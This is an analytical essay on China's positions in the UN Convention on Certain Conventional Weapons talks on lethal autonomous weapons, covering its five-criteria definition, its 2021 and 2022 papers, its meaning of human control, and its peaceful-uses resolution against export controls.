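# China's position on autonomous weapons rules and peaceful uses of AI

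## The treaty talks and China's 2018 call to ban use but not development

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) is the diplomatic term for weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed rules for them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. China takes part in the talks and says it would accept a treaty banning the use of a narrow class of fully autonomous weapons, but not one banning their development or production.

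The main text of the CCW is mostly procedure. Its rules on weapons are in five protocols, which cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Each state chooses which protocols to accept, with a minimum of two. The International Committee of the Red Cross's edition of the treaty, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), gives the steps for adding another. Any party may propose a protocol, and if a majority of the parties, including at least eighteen, agree, a conference open to all states considers it. A resulting protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it. However, the parties work by consensus, which gives every state what Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), calls "an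 effective veto".

Three informal meetings on LAWS took place between 2014 and 2016. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, the parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Any interested state can attend, despite the group's name.

States have never agreed on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS), and the definition determines what a rule would cover. Pytlak (2018), in *Still in pursuit of the unizonk*, recalls a Chinese delegate observing that some in the room were talking about unicorns and others about zebras and donkeys. The ICRC's *红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的观点* (2016), a statement of its views on autonomous weapons, includes any weapon that can find, select and attack targets without human intervention, which covers some weapons already in service. The US Defense Department's 2012 definition,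 quoted in Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, is similar, but China's is far narrower.

### From the 2016 paper to April 2018

China first backed a treaty in writing in December 2016, in its *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016). The delegation wanted states to agree on a definition before discussing anything else, and dismissed "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" as vague. It doubted that LAWS could tell civilians from combatants, and thought it would be difficult to hold anyone accountable for what the weapons did. It also held that LAWS could not make proportionate decisions, which require weighing expected harm to civilians against military gain. It argued that national reviews of new weapons would not solve these problems because the reviews differ from state to state and their findings are not binding.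 China therefore supported "a legally binding protocol on issues related to the use of LAWS", modelled on the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, to fill what it called a legal gap.

China's proposed ban was limited to use from the start. The change in April 2018 is harder to describe because China did two things within a few days, and accounts often treat them as one.

The first was a written position paper, CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.7, which China released in the week of the expert group's session, 9 to 13 April. It contains the five-part definition that China has used ever since. Kania, who studies the Chinese military, writes in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that the paper does not repeat China's 2016 support for a protocol. Instead, Kania found only a call for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms", along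 with a warning against impeding AI development.

The second was a speech on Friday 13 April, the last day, when delegates debated what to do about LAWS. China is third on the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). As quoted by Kania, the delegation announced its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked what this covered and reported in its own statement that day, published by Human Rights Watch, that the call was "limited to use only". Wareham (2018) writes more explicitly in *Report on Activities*, the campaign's record of the session, that China supported a ban on use "but not development or production". The campaign added China, with an asterisk beside its name, to its list of states calling for a ban, which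 grew from 22 to 26 that week.

China made its 2018 call for a ban in a speech, not in its position paper. Campaigners were a little generous in treating the speech as a first, since China had endorsed a binding protocol on use sixteen months earlier. The speech added the word "ban" and a stated wish to start negotiating. It did not bring a protocol any nearer, because France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all rejected new law at the same session, and any one of them could have blocked it. The Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the day of the speech, Kania notes, and a ban on use alone would not have applied to the contest.

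The speech, as reported, refers to "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems" without defining them. It is natural to interpret the term using the position paper from the same week, and China's later papers support that reading, but it remains an inference.

### Five criteria and three weapons

As Kania quotes it, the 2018 paper characterises LAWS by five traits:

1. Lethality. In 2022 China explained this as a sufficient lethal payload.
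2. Autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task".
3. Impossibility of termination: "once started there is no way to terminate the device".
4. Indiscriminate effect: the device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. Evolution: the device learns on its own from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

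Kania read China's 2018 text as calling for a ban only on weapons that have every characteristic it lists. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) made this explicit by applying the prohibition to weapons with "all of the five characteristics".

Three weapons show how much this leaves out. The first is a ship's close-in gun, which detects incoming missiles and fires on them faster than a sailor could, but the crew can switch it off. The second is a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles an area until it finds a target and dives on it, but its operator can call it back. The third is a one-way attack drone that nobody can recall after launch, but it attacks only vehicles that match a fixed library of target images.

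| Criterion | Ship's gun with an off switch | Loitering munition with recall | One-way drone with a fixed library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| Autonomy | Doubtful, since a crew supervises | Meets it only if no operator controls the flight or the strike | Meets it, if the "task" begins at launch |
| Impossibility of termination | Fails: off switch | Fails: recall | Meets it |
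| Indiscriminate effect | Fails: fires only at objects within set parameters | Fails if it hunts a set type of target | Fails: attacks only listed vehicles |
| Evolution | Fails: fixed rules | Fails unless it learns in flight | Fails: the library cannot grow |

Delegates could not agree whether to exclude close-in weapons from the talks, though few governments would want them banned. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) lists these weapons, and systems with a manual override or a self-destruct function, among those whose place in the talks was still under discussion.

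China's wording is harder to apply to the loitering munition. A recall order normally travels by radio, which an enemy can jam. China's text does not settle whether a munition with a recall function has "no way" to terminate if its owner cannot reach it over the battlefield. On a literal reading the function is enough, so a manufacturer could take almost any weapon out of the class by adding a switch that may not work when needed.

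The one-way drone is the most important case for judging China's definition. Under the ICRC's wording, and the American one, it is plainly an autonomous weapon because after launch it picks a vehicle and destroys it without human intervention. It even meets China's third criterion, which sounds the most demanding. It falls outside China's definition because it has a target list and the list is fixed. The list does not make the drone safe, since its software may still mistake an ambulance for an army truck on the same chassis, or strike a vehicle whose crew is trying to surrender. The fourth criterion covers devices that take no account of their targets, so it excludes a drone that takes account of its target and gets it wrong. To bring this drone within China's definition, engineers would have to delete the target list and let the drone work out for itself what to attack, and it is hard to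 see why an army would want that.

The Chinese military has used a broader definition than China's diplomats. Kania cites a 2011 dictionary of People's Liberation Army terms that defines an artificially intelligent weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically, which would arguably include the one-way drone. The entry is old and was written for soldiers, not treaty drafters, but it suggests that the narrower definition reflects China's diplomacy rather than how its armed forces think about the technology.

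Chinese diplomats dispute that the definition is narrow. In passages in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, researchers who interviewed members of the delegation judged the threshold "extremely high" but found that the delegates disagreed because they expected the technology to advance fast. That argument is fair for autonomy and self-learning, where progress could well produce weapons that meet the criteria. It is weaker on the other criteria, because better technology gives no army a reason to want a weapon that it cannot stop and that kills regardless of target.

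Other delegations were less attached to these traits. According to the chair's summary, the group could leave three of China's five for later: lethality, the "stop button" and self-learning.

### Whether such a weapon is already unlawful

A lawyer might object that a ban on this class would forbid nothing new, because international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already prohibits indiscriminate attacks. The CCW's protocol on mines, for example, treats as indiscriminate any placement of a mine by a means that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". The same principle covers a machine that kills regardless of target, so the fourth criterion alone is enough to make a weapon unlawful to use. The other four criteria only narrow China's ban, which would not cover a weapon that kills regardless of target but can be switched off, even though using it is just as unlawful.

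This seems right as an account of what armies may do in battle. A ban limited to weapons with indiscriminate effects covers only weapons that the general rule already prohibits.

Treaties on single weapons have other benefits too, and the blinding laser protocol is the best evidence of them. The ICRC held four expert meetings on battlefield lasers between 1989 and 1991. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) recounts that participants at the last meeting split over whether blinding soldiers with lasers already broke the rule against unnecessary suffering. The vast majority wanted a specific treaty rule anyway. Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who took part in the negotiations, writes that many officials had trouble accepting that the law places any limits on what may be done to enemy soldiers in combat. A rule that names the weapon avoids that argument. It also stigmatizes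 the weapon and can forbid its sale, which a general rule about conduct in battle does little to restrict. China's 2016 complaint about national weapons reviews also supports a specific ban, since a named prohibition would give every reviewer the same answer.

The comparison with blinding lasers makes China's proposal look stronger than it is in one respect. A soldier can aim a blinding laser at a single enemy, and it does not kill, so its legality was open to real dispute until the protocol settled it. China's 2018 definition covers machines that kill regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets, which hardly anyone would defend. The legal gap that China described in 2016 concerned weapons whose ability to distinguish lawful targets was in doubt. The one-way drone with its target library is such a weapon, and the 2018 definition does not cover it.

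### What a ban on use leaves legal

A ban on use alone would let a state research, test, manufacture and stockpile such weapons, and train soldiers to operate them. It is unclear whether the state could also export them, because the campaigners recorded an answer from China on development and production but none on transfer.

International law has previously banned the use of certain weapons first and their development later. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of chemical and biological weapons. According to the foreword to the ICRC edition of the CCW, the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) later prohibited developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring them. A defender of China's position can cite this history to argue that a ban on use is a first step, though the later bans took 47 years for biological weapons and 68 for chemical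 weapons.

Two clauses in the CCW make stockpiles matter more. Article 9 lets a party leave the treaty or a protocol with a year's notice, although a party at war when the year ends stays bound until the war is over. A state with a stockpile could use the weapon as soon as it left, whereas one starting from nothing would need years to build it. Under Article 7, when one side in a war has not accepted a protocol, the states that have accepted it remain bound "in their mutual relations". Those states could argue that they owe the outsider nothing under the protocol, which gives a cautious government a reason to keep the weapon in store.

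The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which China chose as its model, has four articles. Article 1 bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and their transfer to any state or non-state entity. Article 2 requires parties to take feasible precautions, including training their forces, to avoid blinding people with other lasers. Article 3 exempts blindness that is incidental to the legitimate use of lasers, for instance against optical equipment. Article 4 defines permanent blindness. None of the articles mentions development, production or stockpiling. The protocol is therefore a precedent for a ban that leaves these out, but it also bans transfer, so a protocol covering only use would be narrower than China's model.

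The negotiators left out production deliberately. Doswald-Beck reports that ten states wanted to include it and four objected, arguing that a ban on production would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate any. The chairman agreed that the inspections would have to be intrusive. Austria pressed for a ban on transfer, warning that a party might otherwise sell the weapon to a state outside the protocol, which would then use it. That ban was included, but the outcome was still uncertain two days before the text was settled. The verification argument is, if anything, stronger for autonomous weapons, because an inspector can examine a laser, but the difference between a drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that does not may lie in its software.

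The negotiators of the ban on blinding lasers defined the weapon more broadly than China's five criteria define autonomous weapons. Many lasers have more than one purpose, and France took "specifically designed" to mean designed exclusively for blinding, which would have exempted any weapon with a second function. The ICRC urged delegates to prevent this, and Article 1 accordingly covers weapons for which blinding is the "sole combat function" or "one of their combat functions". The five criteria, by contrast, exclude an autonomous weapon that has even one additional feature, such as an off switch.

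China was constructive in the laser negotiations once it joined them. Beforehand, it had said nothing about lasers except that it wanted the conference to concentrate on landmines, but it agreed to negotiate in the first session. It later opposed a German draft as too weak because the draft banned ordering soldiers to blind people but would not have covered a soldier who did so without orders.

China also had a product at stake. In spring 1995, the Chinese company Norinco was marketing a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia, with a leaflet that listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among the device's main uses. By the following year, Norinco appeared to have withdrawn it. The US Army received orders to stop its own rifle-mounted laser while the conference was still in session. The protocol required neither step, because it does not forbid manufacture.

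The best argument for banning only the use of a weapon is that there is little point in making one that nobody may fire or sell. This applies only partly to autonomous weapons, because a weapon that met China's five criteria would need much the same sensors, navigation and target-recognition software as one-way drones, which China's definition leaves legal to build, sell and use. Armies would keep developing this technology whatever the protocol prohibited.

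## The 2021 paper on military AI and the 2022 split into unacceptable and acceptable weapons

In December 2021 China widened the subject from autonomous weapons to military AI in general. Li Song, its arms control ambassador, presented a position paper on 13 December at the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, a meeting the parties hold about every five years to review how the treaty is working. CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021) described it as China's first position paper on regulating military AI. The paper, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), has a short preamble and eight headings. It does not use the word "autonomous" or repeat the five criteria or China's support for a protocol on use.

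| Heading | What China asks of states |
|---|---|
| Strategic security | Develop and use military AI prudently, and do not seek "absolute military advantage" |
| Military policy | Never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony, or use a lead in AI to undermine another country's sovereignty |
| Law and ethics | Make sure new weapons comply with international humanitarian law, reduce collateral casualties, and observe "national or regional ethical norms" |
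| Technological security | Keep weapons under human control, try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time, protect AI data and restrict its military use |
| Research and development | Show more "self-restraint", build in human-machine interaction over a weapon's whole life, hold humans responsible and train operators |
| Risk management | Regulate by tier and category, avoid premature use of technologies that may have serious consequences, and limit proliferation |
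| Rule-making | Hold talks open to all, including companies and researchers, and work towards a "universal international regime" |
| International cooperation | Help developing countries to govern AI, and keep technology open to all |

Most of these are general appeals. No government admits to pursuing hegemony, and China offered no test to distinguish an absolute military advantage from an ordinary one. The legal part mostly restates duties that states already have, while the ethical standard would vary by country or region. Each army would judge for itself when a technology was ready, although the call to avoid "premature use" sounds more practical than the others.

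The firmest language is under technological security, the only heading where the English text uses "must". An engineer could design a weapon to meet these demands, and a tester could check whether an operator's order to stop reaches it. The demands also apply to weapons that the 2018 definition leaves out. The one-way drone with a fixed target library, for example, fails the 2021 demand for suspension at any time. But China softened that demand by writing that "efforts must be made" to ensure suspension, so a state that tried and failed could still say it had complied. The requests for operator training and an "accountability mechanism" are also specific enough for a defence ministry to show what it has done about them.

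The paper bans no weapons and has no inspections or reporting by which states could check on one another. Its only limit on research is self-restraint. Li told the conference that great powers in particular "should exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems", according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. Neither Li's remark nor the paper includes an example of a project that a restrained government would cancel. The heading on military policy is written on the assumption that states will go on developing advanced weapons.

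### Whether the 2021 paper constrains anyone

Two weeks after the conference, the technology news site The Next Web dismissed the paper as "gibberish". Its article, *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021), objected that China had said nothing about restricting machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves. The Takshashila Institution's *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI* was friendlier, but found little more in the paper than a suggestion that countries "debate, discuss, and perhaps eschew" putting AI into weapons.

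The Next Web was right about the text but went too far in saying that neither China nor the United States had any rules on such weapons. A US Defense Department directive dating from 2012 requires designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, 2024). "Appropriate" is no more exact than China's wording, but the directive binds the department's own staff. China's paper makes recommendations to all countries and mentions no rule that the Chinese military has adopted for itself.

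China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later described the 2021 paper as a set of "systematic perspectives and recommendations" on developing and using military AI responsibly, and China's *Working paper* (2025), sent to the CCW parties that November, still lists it among China's proposals for regulating the field. It was never a draft weapons ban. Military AI includes software for logistics, intelligence and planning as well as weapons, and a ban would make no sense for most of it. That is a good reason not to fault the paper for failing to prohibit killer robots, but it does not explain why the paper contains so few commitments. China could have asked governments to publish how they review new weapons, or to report accidents, without banning anything.

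### Unacceptable and acceptable systems

China returned to autonomous weapons in July 2022 with a working paper for the expert group, CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.6. China argued that autonomy raises humanitarian concerns only when it is part of the "killing chain", which runs from observation and orientation to decision and action. It excluded reconnaissance drones from the chain, although observation is the first step. This makes it hard to classify a drone that finds a target by itself and passes the location to a missile battery.

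China's main proposal was to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. Unacceptable weapons are those that meet all five criteria. For these, states "could consider" a legal instrument modelled on the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. The choice of model suggests that this offer was no broader than the one China made in 2018, because the protocol leaves development and production legal. However, China wrote of prohibiting "such weapons systems" and did not repeat that the ban would cover only their use.

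Acceptable weapons may have "a high degree of autonomy" as long as they are always under human control. People must be able to suspend them at any time, and the weapons must comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution. China took the two firmest demands of the 2021 paper and made them conditions for classing a weapon as acceptable. It also dropped the wording about making efforts, so a weapon is acceptable only if people can suspend it.

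According to paragraph 11, the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" the five criteria, which suggests an open list. But the ban proposed in paragraph 12 covers only weapons that have all five. States could extend the ban by adding traits if any one trait were enough to prohibit a weapon, but if a weapon must have them all, adding a sixth can only narrow the ban, because some weapons with the first five will lack it.

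At the meeting, Canada worried that the emphasis on lethality would leave the door open to non-lethal autonomous weapons. Acheson (2022) reports in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons* that China replied that the five features "cannot be singled out and must be taken together", and so saw no problem with including lethality. This confirms Canada's point, because if a weapon must have all five features to fall under the ban, a non-lethal one is exempt however autonomous or indiscriminate it may be. In *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, a group of Chinese experts later paraphrased the passage as meaning that unacceptable systems "should meet, but not be limited to" the five. On that wording, any further trait would be another condition a weapon had to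 meet before the ban applied. The open-ended phrase may be only a diplomatic precaution against closing the list too early, but nothing China has published since uses it to extend the ban to more weapons.

### The weapons in between

Many weapons fit neither category. The one-way drone falls outside the prohibition, but it is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. Another drone might be steered by an operator until jamming cuts the radio link, and then complete the attack alone. It does not meet China's criterion of autonomy during the "entire process", because a person controlled it for part of the task, but it was not "always under human control" either. An indiscriminate weapon that can be switched off also fits neither category.

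The working paper has no rule for these cases. In an article for the Lieber Institute, Mako reads it as regulating every system that does not meet all five criteria, which would put all three weapons in the regulated category. The paper could also be read more strictly, as barring the use of any weapon that fails the conditions for acceptability. The text gives that reading slight support, since the conditions would otherwise have no purpose, but it does not prohibit weapons that fail them.

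A rival proposal from the same session shows that the gap was avoidable. Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden also suggested two tracks. According to Acheson's summary, they would outlaw lethal autonomous weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" and regulate the rest. Every lethal autonomous weapon would therefore be either banned or regulated, whether or not it had a target list or could learn. However, "completely" is also open to interpretation, and Canada pointed out that some of the European wording only restated existing law.

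For acceptable weapons, China asked for "tiered and categorized regulation" and left the content to governments, which should "decide on their own specific measures and implementation mechanism". They could compare their approaches through case studies and scenario workshops. There are practical reasons for this, since a ship's gun and a long-range drone need different safeguards. But China had complained about national weapons reviews in 2016, and its 2022 rules for acceptable weapons would have the same defects. The campaign Stop Killer Robots made much the same objection to national best practices at the July session, warning of "substantial disparities" between countries. Outsiders would also find it difficult to check China's own practice because, as Mako notes, it discloses very little about how it reviews its weapons.

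Even so, China was less reluctant than some other large military powers at that session. It was willing to discuss a new legal prohibition, although for a class of weapon that might never exist. Russia denied that any new rules were necessary. The United Kingdom held that existing law was suitable and proposed a manual on applying it, and the United States defended non-binding instruments.

The expert group has since worked with a much broader description. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The group recorded provisional consensus on the draft, so China did not block it. Accepting a broad description commits China to little while the prohibitions remain unsettled, and they still are. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block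 legal rules on AI weapons* that the Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, removed the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate for further work.

### What "human control" means

Both categories depend on human control, and China's language about it has changed. In 2016 China rejected "meaningful human control" as vague and asked for a "strict definition" of the human role. The 2018 paper, as Kania quotes it, recommended human-machine interaction to prevent indiscriminate killing caused by "breakaway from human control". In 2021 China said weapons "must be under human control", and in 2022 it described acceptable weapons as "always" under human control. Chinese diplomats have since repeated the phrase without the strict definition China once wanted, so it is no clearer than "meaningful human control".

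The 2022 description of acceptable weapons comes closest to defining human control. In it, "always under human control" means that people can use the weapons safely and reliably, suspend them at any time and keep them within the law. Control in this sense is largely the power to stop a weapon, and nobody has to approve each strike. Specialists describe this as having a human "on the loop", supervising, rather than "in the loop", giving permission. Kania and Mako both think China's approach is closer to the supervisory model. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, find "many shades of grey" in how China understands the relationship between humans and machines.

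Chinese and American experts have tried to define terms more exactly in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings, an American think tank, and the Tsinghua centre have run since 2019. Each side has compiled a glossary. The Chinese experts point out that meaningful human control is "not an official military term". They take it to mean that a person confirms the machine's work at critical points, including target verification and the moment before a strike. The American experts say it requires an informed and conscious decision to use the weapon, enough information about the target and the context to know that the strike is lawful, and proper design, testing and training.

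These differences matter for a loitering munition that picks its own target while an operator watches and can call it back. It meets the 2022 description of an acceptable weapon if the recall works and the munition can keep within the law. It fails the Chinese experts' version because nobody confirms the target before the strike. Under the American version, whether it passes depends on how much the operator knew. Mako writes that China has always held to "Meaningful Human Control", but neither the 2021 nor the 2022 paper contains that phrase. China's own experts also define the phrase in a way that is stricter than the government's wording.

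The draft that states discussed in the expert group in January 2026 listed criteria for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). Human Rights Watch complained that the draft did not clearly prohibit weapons that lack such control, and that negotiators had deleted a requirement that the weapons' effects be predictable and explainable to the people responsible. China's papers have no comparable list of criteria.

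A newer Chinese statement may go further. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that humans must always have the final power of decision, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). If he meant the decision to carry out each attack, this would require more than an off switch. He could equally have meant a commander's decision to launch the weapon, and he did not specify which, at least in Xinhua's summary.

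### The four principles of October 2026

Two weeks later, on 8 October, Sun Xiaobo, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, spoke in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) lists Sun's four principles for military AI as human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. China had offered a longer list in February at a summit on military AI in Spain. Its delegation there also spoke of "AI for good" and "agile governance", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

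All four principles draw on the 2021 paper. Sun said that weapons "must remain under human control" and that humans must remain "the ultimate responsible actors". This combines the paper's demands on technological security and on research. Responsible use corresponds to the paper's call for prudence, and Sun repeated its warning against seeking absolute military superiority. Differentiated regulation is a new name for regulation by tier and category, and inclusive consultation is a shorter version of the paper's heading on rule-making.

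China Daily's account of the speech does not mention the 2021 demand that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time, the request for self-restraint in research, or unacceptable weapons. "Differentiated regulation" could include a ban on such weapons as its strictest tier, but the phrase could also describe national rules that prohibit nothing.

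## China's argument that controls must not block civilian AI or developing countries' access

China Daily reports that in the same October 2026 speech, Sun Xiaobo also asked for a balance between security regulation and peaceful applications, and called peaceful use "an inalienable right of all countries under international law". China has made some version of this argument in all its main papers on autonomous weapons and military AI since 2018. It uses the argument against broad treaty rules on weapons and against export controls, where the argument is much stronger. Export controls are national rules that forbid selling sensitive goods and technology abroad or require a licence to do so.

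### How the argument runs

China's early statements of this argument were short. In its 2018 position paper, as Kania describes it, China warned against impeding AI development. In 2021, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs added a reason in the closing paragraph of its paper on military AI. The ministry argued that AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military applications, so governments that regulate the military side should avoid "overstretching the notion of national security" and remove "man-made barriers" in science.

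China applied this argument to weapons rules in paragraph 9 of its 2022 working paper. It argued that a weapon can be autonomous at one link of the killing chain, such as finding a target, without striking indiscriminately, so "general prohibitions or restrictions" could weaken countries' legitimate defences "and even their rights to use relevant technologies peacefully". The conclusion about defence follows from the premise, but the one about peaceful use does not, because the premise concerns only weapons and China did not explain how a rule on weapons would affect a hospital or a factory. In paragraph 5, China gave dual use as a reason to keep the talks narrow, arguing that a broader discussion would bring more objections and make any outcome harder to reach. That forecast is probably right, but it is not evidence that weapons rules would harm civilian technology.

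*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, contains the fullest version of this argument. It accuses "a handful of countries" with a "small yard with high fences" mentality of restricting developing countries' technology in the name of non-proliferation. The phrase comes from Washington, where Biden administration officials used it to describe their own technology restrictions. The chapter on military AI commits China to eliminating "deliberately created sci-tech barriers", and the chapter on non-proliferation opposes export controls as "a tool for decoupling".

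Across these texts, China argues that because armies and civilians use the same technology, broad controls restrict civilian as well as military work, and that poorer countries lose the most. China seldom defends this last claim, but an obvious defence is that poorer countries buy most of their advanced technology abroad, so they have few alternatives when a supplier refuses to sell.

Fu Cong repeated the argument in the Security Council on 24 November 2026, in a debate on resolving conflicts amid rapid technological change. According to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), Fu asked states to protect every country's right to use technology peacefully and to avoid "erecting technological barriers". In Xinhua's account, Fu objected to barriers between countries and did not mention a weapons treaty.

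### The expert group's principle

The CCW expert group has accepted part of this argument. One of its guiding principles is that discussions and measures under the treaty "should not hamper progress in or access to peaceful uses" of intelligent autonomous technologies. This wording was already in its *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), though people usually date the principle to 2019, when the group settled its final list.

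The report does not attribute any of its ten principles to a particular state, so it does not establish that this one came from China, which had issued its warning about impeding AI that April. Because the group adopted the report by consensus, governments that wanted a broad ban also accepted the principle.

The principle also supports China's argument less than its wording suggests, because it covers only measures taken "within the context of the CCW", not licences that governments require under their own laws. Under the same list, states that develop autonomous weapons should consider the risks of proliferation and of terrorists acquiring them, and it is hard to see how a state could act on that without controlling some sales. China partly accepts this. In its UN submission *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs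 asked states to reduce the proliferation risks of military AI "while not hindering innovation and peaceful uses".

Some delegations in 2018 also warned that autonomous weapons themselves might undermine confidence in civilian uses of the same technology. If they were right, a clear rule against the weapons would help the civilian industry.

### The General Assembly resolution

China took the wider complaint to the UN General Assembly in October 2021 with a draft resolution, "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses in the Context of International Security". It was the first arms-control measure China had proposed at the UN in thirty years, according to Zhang (2021), in *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution*. In the white paper's summary, the resolution affirms every state's right to "the fullest possible exchange" of technology, equipment and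 materials for peaceful purposes, and calls for an end to "undue restrictions" on developing countries. It covers science and technology in general, not just AI, and like most Assembly resolutions it is not binding.

In *Statement by Ambassador Shen Jian at the Thematic Debate*, the Chinese disarmament ambassador Shen Jian (2024) traced the right to peaceful uses to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and UN resolutions. Each of the three treaties protects peaceful uses in its own field, as part of a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make any, and parties to the two conventions give up biological and chemical weapons altogether. No treaty makes a similar bargain for AI or computer chips, so China is arguing by analogy when it claims the same right there.

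The Assembly first adopted the resolution on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, 2021). It adopted a second version in 2022 and a third on 2 December 2024. The third passed by 105 votes to 53, with 24 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's 2024 record of the same title. Between 2021 and 2024, China's resolution gained 27 votes in favour, while the number of votes against stayed at 53. Abstentions fell by eight, and 19 more states took part in the vote.

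The white paper describes the 2022 and 2024 results as an "overwhelming majority". This overstates the 2024 result, when 58 per cent of participating states voted in favour. In 2021 the resolution passed even though fewer than half of participating states voted for it, because abstentions do not count towards the result.

*The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 27 sponsors. Thirteen were African, and the others included Russia, Cuba, Pakistan and Syria. Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, four of the largest developing economies, did not sponsor the resolution.

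The United States and its allies cast most of the votes against China's resolution. Many of these countries belong to supplier groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods that each will control. China takes part in the group for nuclear goods, but the white paper mentions only "contacts" with Wassenaar and with the groups for missile technology and for chemical and biological materials. Members see refusing sales as a way to keep weapons technology from governments and armed groups they distrust. The resolution would make such refusals look illegitimate, even though there is no agreed test for which ones are "undue".

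In 2024 Shen said that China had made "utmost efforts" to address other countries' concerns in the new draft, but the opponents were not persuaded. In a separate vote on one paragraph of the preamble, the First Committee kept it by 87 to 53, with 22 abstentions (UN General Assembly, 2024).

A year later, Shen (2025) said in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate* that the resolution urged countries to "lift undue export control measures". Shen also announced that China wanted to draw up guiding principles on peaceful uses. These principles could provide the missing test if states that impose controls helped write them.

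The draft that Sun announced in October 2026 passed the First Committee on 31 October, Beijing time. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said in Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026) that it asks states to weigh development and security together, strengthen the UN's role, and avoid restrictive measures that conflict with their own international obligations. The last request is milder than Shen's version, because a government that believes its export controls are lawful can agree to it without changing them.

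The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 4 December, Beijing time. In Xinhua's *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (2026), another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, welcomed what he called a high vote in favour, but the article does not include vote totals. Guo still described the text as demanding an end to undue restrictions. He said the technology gap between rich and poor countries was widening, and that abusing export controls to build a "sci-tech iron curtain" had no popular support.

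### American chips and Chinese drones

American controls on computer chips are the strongest evidence for China's argument. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, although it has changed the limits several times. A chip used to train software to read X-rays can also be used to train software to recognise tanks. The rules set limits by the chip's performance and destination, so they can block a sale to a Chinese university or hospital for work unrelated to weapons. This is the harm to civilian work that China describes, and it happens without any treaty on autonomous weapons.

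The strongest defence of the American rules also rests on chips being dual-use. A seller cannot see what a chip is doing once it is in a foreign data centre, so a rule that applied only to military buyers would be easy to evade. This is a serious reason for controlling chips, but controls broad enough to prevent such evasion will also block some harmless civilian projects.

The 2022 chip rules cannot explain why China began its campaign, because the resolution dates from 2021. China already had a grievance by then, since the United States had restricted sales to the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2019. The chip rules also do not fit the claim that poorer countries lose the most, because the main target is China, which has the world's second-largest economy.

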